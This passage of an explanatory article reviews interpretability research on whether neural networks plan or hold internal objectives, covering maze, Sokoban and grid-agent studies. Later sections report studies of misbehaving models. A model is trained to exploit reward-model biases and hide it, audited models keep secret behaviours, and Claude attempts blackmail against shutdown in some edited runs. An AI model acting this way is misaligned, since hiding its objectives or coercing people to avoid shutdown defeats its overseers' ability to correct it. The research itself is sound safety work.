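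There are other reasons not to extend the result to large language models. The sum is the same whatever the order of the examples, whereas reordering the examples in a prompt often changes a language model's answer. Real attention heads also convert their weights into shares that add up to 1, unlike the simplified head. Other methods, such as calculating the best slope directly, lead to the same prediction, so accurate predictions don't prove that a model is using gradient descent.

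The algorithm also lacks parts of a search. It improves a single slope without comparing alternatives. Its objective is at most implicit, because the squared error does not appear in the attention head's sum. Later steps use the remaining errors on the examples, but no part of the network has to represent the total error or the aim of reducing it.

### From a future word to an objective

Each system has a different combination of the four abilities:

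| System | Represents a future step or word | Holds several options | Evaluates them | Chooses by an objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban network | Yes, confirmed by intervention | Yes, competing routes | Yes, by obstacles and route strength | Borderline, route strength ignores length |
| Leela's network | Yes, confirmed by intervention | Some evidence | Indirect evidence | Not shown |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, couplet | Yes, confirmed by intervention | Yes, two rhymes | Not shown | Not shown |
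| Qwen3-14B, choice of article | Yes, confirmed by intervention | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Gemma-3-27B, couplets | The rhyme, confirmed by intervention | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Models in path-finding tasks | Information only | Information only | Not shown | Not shown |
| Transformers fitting a line | No | No, one slope | Through errors on the examples | Implicit |

Few of the language model studies looked for evaluation, and their tasks hardly require it. Almost any rhyme will complete a couplet, and "accountant" is the only obvious answer to its question. Search becomes useful when several options look plausible and most of them fail later, as in Sokoban. Hanna and Ameisen say they used simple tasks because models of up to 14 billion weights struggle with complex planning. Tracing features in more capable models is difficult because it requires access to the activations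 and an expensive second network for each model. A model that compares options in its chain of thought also needs to do only part of the search in each forward pass.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training puts little pressure on language models to plan, because the model always predicts the next word from the correct preceding text. If it fails to predict "an", the training text supplies the word anyway, and "accountant" is then easy to predict. Under reinforcement learning, a model continues from its own words, even after a bad start. They expect this to create more pressure to plan, though they did not compare the two kinds of training. The Sokoban network learned only from the results of its own moves, and after 19 million of its 2 billion training steps it had the mechanism that makes its routes compete.

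## Probing a model while it acts as an agent

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a language model that moves through a small grid one step at a time. This task falls between playing whole levels, as the Sokoban network does, and finishing a couplet, as the language models in the rhyme studies did. They compared the model's moves with the best possible ones, then probed its activations for a map and a plan. The model was GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI that writes out its reasoning before it answers.

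### Walking to the goal

At every step, the prompt gives the model the rules and the current grid as text, with one token for each square. The grid shows the walls, the agent's position and the goal. The model reasons, then names one of four directions. A program moves the agent, draws the new grid and calls the model again. The prompt leaves out earlier moves and reasoning, so the model reasons from scratch at each step.

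The grids were 7 to 15 squares wide and ranged from fully open to mazes without loops. The share of the model's moves that lay on a shortest route fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% on open grids to 66.6% in the densest mazes. Arghal and colleagues set the model to low reasoning effort because otherwise it did not finish reasoning about the hardest grids, even with 10,000 tokens.

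They then mirrored the grids, rotated them, transposed them, or swapped the start and the goal. These changes don't affect the length of the best route, and over 300 pairs of grids they made no statistically significant difference to the model's performance. So the model's performance does not seem to depend on a grid's orientation. But if the original grids already had goals in every direction, a directional preference, such as for going right, would help on as many grids as it hurt, and the comparison could miss it.

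Keys had a clearer effect. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17%. Of its wrong moves, 75% were towards the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and a key lay on one of them, the model collected the key in 67.3% of runs.

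Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games. The prompt may also have contributed, since it explained at length how keys open doors. Renaming the key with a meaningless word would help separate these explanations. If the attraction to the key disappeared even though the prompt still explained what the object did, the attraction would probably have come from associations in the weights.

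The researchers also tested grids covered in fog that lifted only near the agent. GPT-OSS-20B then ran into walls and walked towards dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a leading model at the time, avoided the walls but also retraced its steps for no reason. Both models reasoned almost entirely about the next move, even though they could read their move history. In theory, a model can use its text to record a search and back out of dead ends, but these models rarely did so. The rest of the study used grids without fog.

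### A blurred map and a short plan

To look for a map, Arghal and colleagues recorded activations at the last three tokens before the reasoning and the last three after it. A probe received an activation vector and the coordinates of a square, and predicted what was on that square. On grids 11 squares wide, a linear probe was right 39.1% of the time and a small neural network 75.7%. The resulting map nearly always marked the goal's true square as the goal, but it often marked neighbouring squares too, and it identified walls poorly. Its best guesses for the positions of the agent and the goal were on average less than two steps off, even on the largest grids.

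The risk that a probe computes part of its answer itself matters most for plans, because a probe that can read the map could work out a route that the model never planned. Arghal and colleagues therefore made their plan decoder predict ten moves at once. A decoder that predicted moves one by one could start from a vague hint of "right" and add the moves that usually follow, producing a coherent route that was not in the activations.

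They also built decoders with one, two and four layers, and the two-layer version did best overall. If the decoder were solving the maze itself, more layers should have helped. The result is therefore some evidence that it wasn't, though a larger decoder can also do worse because it has too few training examples.

A prediction of $N$ moves counted as correct only if every move matched what the agent went on to do:

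$$\Pr\big[\hat a_1 = a_1,\ \ldots,\ \hat a_N = a_N\big]$$

Random guessing would achieve $0.25^N$. The table compares the probes before and after the reasoning, using the two-layer decoder for the moves.

| What the probe had to predict | Before the reasoning | After the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of each square | 75% correct | 60% correct |
| Distance to the goal | off by 3.2 steps on average | off by 2.7 steps on average |
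| Next move | 41.5% correct | 66.5% correct |
| Next five moves | 7.3% correct | lower |

After the reasoning, the decoder was better at predicting up to four moves and worse at predicting five or more. The difference for long plans is based on few cases, since 7.3% of the 300 test runs is only 22. Random guessing would get five moves right 0.1% of the time, but a decoder whose only information was that the goal was down and to the right would beat that rate.

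The word "plan" may also be too strong. The model chose only the first of these moves in the call that the probe examined. It chose the second in a new call, with a new grid and new reasoning. The decoder therefore predicted what the model would do later. That may require only a map and a consistent way of moving, just as one can predict the later numbers from a model that counts in twos, even if it hasn't planned them.

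Arghal and colleagues then checked whether the model's wrong moves were right on its decoded map. If the map shows the goal too far to the left, for example, a step to the left can be right on the map and wrong in the grid. On average, 57.9% of the wrong moves were right on the decoded map, which suggests that the model often pursued the goal with a poor idea of where things were.

The strength of this evidence depends on how often such matches happen by chance. When the goal lies diagonally across an open grid, two of the four directions are right, so many mistaken moves will count as right even on a badly wrong map. The model's moves also fit the true grid somewhat better than the decoded map, with about 87% right on the grid and 82.5% on the map. The map did better when the researchers accepted several possible positions for the agent and the goal, but every extra position gives more moves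 a chance to count as right. Comparing the moves with a map decoded from a different run would help show how many matches happen by chance.

### Why the patching results settle little

Arghal and colleagues tested whether the map causes the moves by copying activations between runs on paired grids. The two grids in a pair had the agent or the goal in a different place, and no move was right in both. Copying activations at a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts. Copying them at all layers changed it, but only when the activations came from the grid tokens or the token just before the action.

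The model may be using its map even when a patch fails, because after a patch at one layer, attention in later layers can still draw on the unchanged grid or on the move already chosen in the reasoning text. Nor do the successful patches show that the model uses the map. Replacing the grid's activations at every layer amounts to changing the prompt, since later positions receive what they would have received from the other grid. At the token before the action, the patch includes the vector from which the network calculates its next word, so it replaces the decision itself.

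Arghal and colleagues think the information is spread over many layers, and they leave the causal question open. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports a similar difficulty. A probe on the last few reasoning tokens predicted fairly well how firmly a model had settled on an action, with a rank correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.64 for a length-based baseline. But transplanting parts of the probed representation from another run did not reliably control the action. The paper notes that the representation may still matter, because the interventions covered only certain layers and directions.

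### Where the longer plan might go

The shift during reasoning may occur because the model writes its plan down and no longer needs to keep it in its activations. A July 2026 study from Anthropic, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, offers some support. Suppressing the most active concepts inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered its scores on school mathematics problems much more when it had to answer directly than when it wrote out the steps.

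The probe may also have missed a plan that is still in the activations. It read activations at three tokens and three layers, and the model may keep its map at the grid or reasoning tokens. Or the model may have no plan beyond the next move after it finishes reasoning, because the program requires only one move.

Reading the reasoning is an easy first check. If it mentions only the next move, the text is unlikely to contain the rest of a plan. A proper experiment would ask for the next five moves in one answer, using pairs of runs on the same grid in which the model makes the same first move but then goes round a wall on different sides. The experimenter would keep the text of one run but replace its activations with the other run's, at all layers, at the tokens between the reasoning and the answer. If the answer switches to the other route, the plan was in those activations and the probe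 missed it. If the answer keeps to the written route, the experimenter can edit the route in the text. If the answer then follows the edit, the later moves depend on the text. If neither change affects the answer, the model is probably working out the route again from the grid.

### Stricter tests for an internal optimiser

A model can have an internal map of its environment without having an objective or searching the map, so a probe that decodes the map accurately is not enough to show that the network contains an internal optimiser.

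Researchers would have to find a representation of the goal that is separate from the next action. In the grid, moving the goal farther along the same corridor should change this representation even though the next move stays the same.

Changing the representation should then make the agent pursue the new target competently, going round walls and choosing a short route over a long one. Stopping the old behaviour is not enough, because any damage to the network can do that. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) uses a suitable scoring rule. It intervenes on attention heads while a model writes code, and another model classifies the result as carrying out the new sub-goal, the old one, a mixture or neither. Only code that carries out the new sub-goal counts as a success.

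A network could still pass by switching between practised routines. The test therefore has to include goals and layouts that the researchers did not use to find the representation, and preferably some that training never rewarded.

Finally, the researchers should repeat the test without the reasoning text and notes. If re-aiming works only when the model can write, the search may run through the text, as it does in Ma and Sojoudi's hand-built network. The optimiser would then be in the loop as a whole rather than in a single forward pass.

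### Moving the cheese inside a network

The closest match to these tests in a maze is *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), which studied a network that had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

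Halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels encoded where the cheese was. Each channel is a 16-by-16 grid of numbers laid over the maze. Mini and colleagues replaced these 11 channels with those from other mazes and checked the network's preferred move at the square where the paths to the cheese and to the corner split. The move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. They then increased one of the 32,768 numbers in the 128 channels, and the network often moved to the matching part of the maze instead of to the real cheese.

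This is a goal representation that an experimenter can edit, and the edits work even for places where the cheese never appeared in training. The network also uses no text. But the edits only partly redirected the network. With all 11 channels edited, its probability of taking each step of the direct route to a chosen square averaged 0.695 across all squares in mazes 13 squares wide. At that rate, the network would walk a ten-step route without a wrong step only about 3% of the time, though it might recover from some errors. Moving the real cheese worked better, so other parts of the network must also track it.

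Nothing in the study shows that the network compares routes, and one result is evidence against this. The network was more likely to go for the cheese when the cheese was close in a straight line, even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps needed to reach it. A planner would base its choice on the number of steps. The network may just have good rules for walking towards a marked spot.

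Features that researchers can change in a similar way have been harder to find in transformers. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024) used sparse autoencoders, networks that split activations into many separate features, because earlier researchers had struggled to intervene on the map features that their probes found.

### Swapping an unspoken concept

The Anthropic study from July 2026 has more success with editing a language model. Its method, the Jacobian lens, looks for directions in the activations that make the model more likely to say a particular word, either now or later. For each layer $\ell$, the researchers calculate

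$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

which is the average effect of a small change at position $t$ on the network's final vector at the same or a later position $t'$, over a thousand texts. Combining $J_\ell$ with the matrix that turns final vectors into word scores gives one direction for each word. About 25 of these directions are typically active at once in the middle layers. Together they account for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations.

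When Claude is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, "spider" is active inside it, though the word is in neither the question nor the answer. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 questions of this kind, a swap produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. The same swap also worked on different questions about a country, as replacing "France" with "China" made the model give China's capital, language and continent. Across 16 kinds of question, 76 of 192 swaps worked, and 101 worked at double strength.

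The results also suggest why a probe can read something that is hard to change. The researchers trained probes for the unspoken concepts and split each probe's direction into a combination of word directions and a remainder. The word-direction part usually made up only 10% to 15% of the direction, but swapping it changed 61% of the answers. Swapping the remainder changed 28%, and 6% when the researchers stopped it from acting through the word directions.

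One experiment comes closer to finding a goal. The Anthropic researchers showed the model a series of choices between A and B that ended in A, told it that the last outcome had made it happy or sad, and asked it to repeat or switch accordingly. Replacing the internal concept for "repeat" with the one for "switch", or the reverse, reversed its choice, although it could write only one letter. When they changed a planned rhyme in the same way, the words before it changed to fit.

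These edits meet several of the tests, because they change an internal concept and the model uses the new one competently without writing any reasoning. But "spider" is a fact, and "repeat" is an instruction for a single choice that the prompt had already named. Neither requires the model to search for a way to reach a goal. Swapping the model's internal representation of the goal's position in a maze would be a better test, if the model represents positions in a form that the lens can find. The lens covers only concepts that fit in one token, and the researchers say that well-practised behaviour may bypass these directions.

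The researchers also edited the model in a longer scenario, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 plays an email assistant that learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down. Before the model writes anything, directions for "leverage", "survival", "fake" and "fictional" are active. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 ordinary runs, but it did in 13 of 180 runs when the researchers suppressed the directions for "fake", "fictional" and similar words. A belief about the situation therefore affects what the model does as an agent. However, the experiment did not change any goal, and the model could still reason in writing.

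### Audits of hidden objectives

Another approach is to train a model towards an objective and see whether investigators can find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and others trained a model on text saying that reward models, the networks that score answers during training, have certain biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. The model learned to exploit these biases and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. The model also exploited biases that were described in the text but that it had never been rewarded for exploiting. This behaviour is evidence that it had learned a general objective rather than a list of separate habits.

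When the Anthropic researchers applied their lens to this model, "reward" and "bias" were active at the start of its answers, even to "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared in a comparison model. The words may reflect the model's objective, or what it had learned about itself. A second model, trained to cheat on programming tasks, makes the second explanation plausible. Words such as "fake" and "secretly" were active in it after it had read documents describing such cheating, but before reinforcement learning had rewarded it for cheating. A better test would be to swap "reward" for a different concept in the first model. If the model then tried just as skilfully to please a teacher or a customer, the representation would be directing its behaviour.

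In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) extended such audits to 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. They trained the models not to confess. An automated investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right.

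With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. With this tool, another model writes many varied text openings, and the audited model continues them without the usual chat format. Tools that read or alter activations helped less. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the milder training against confessing, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations. Steering the models towards honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%.

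These figures measure how well an investigator can find a tendency, which is useful for deciding whether a model is safe to release. They provide little evidence about internal optimisers, because a model can flatter out of habit and the correct answer in each audit only describes behaviour. To test whether the tools can detect a search, researchers would need networks whose workings they already know, such as the Sokoban player, and others that play equally well without searching.
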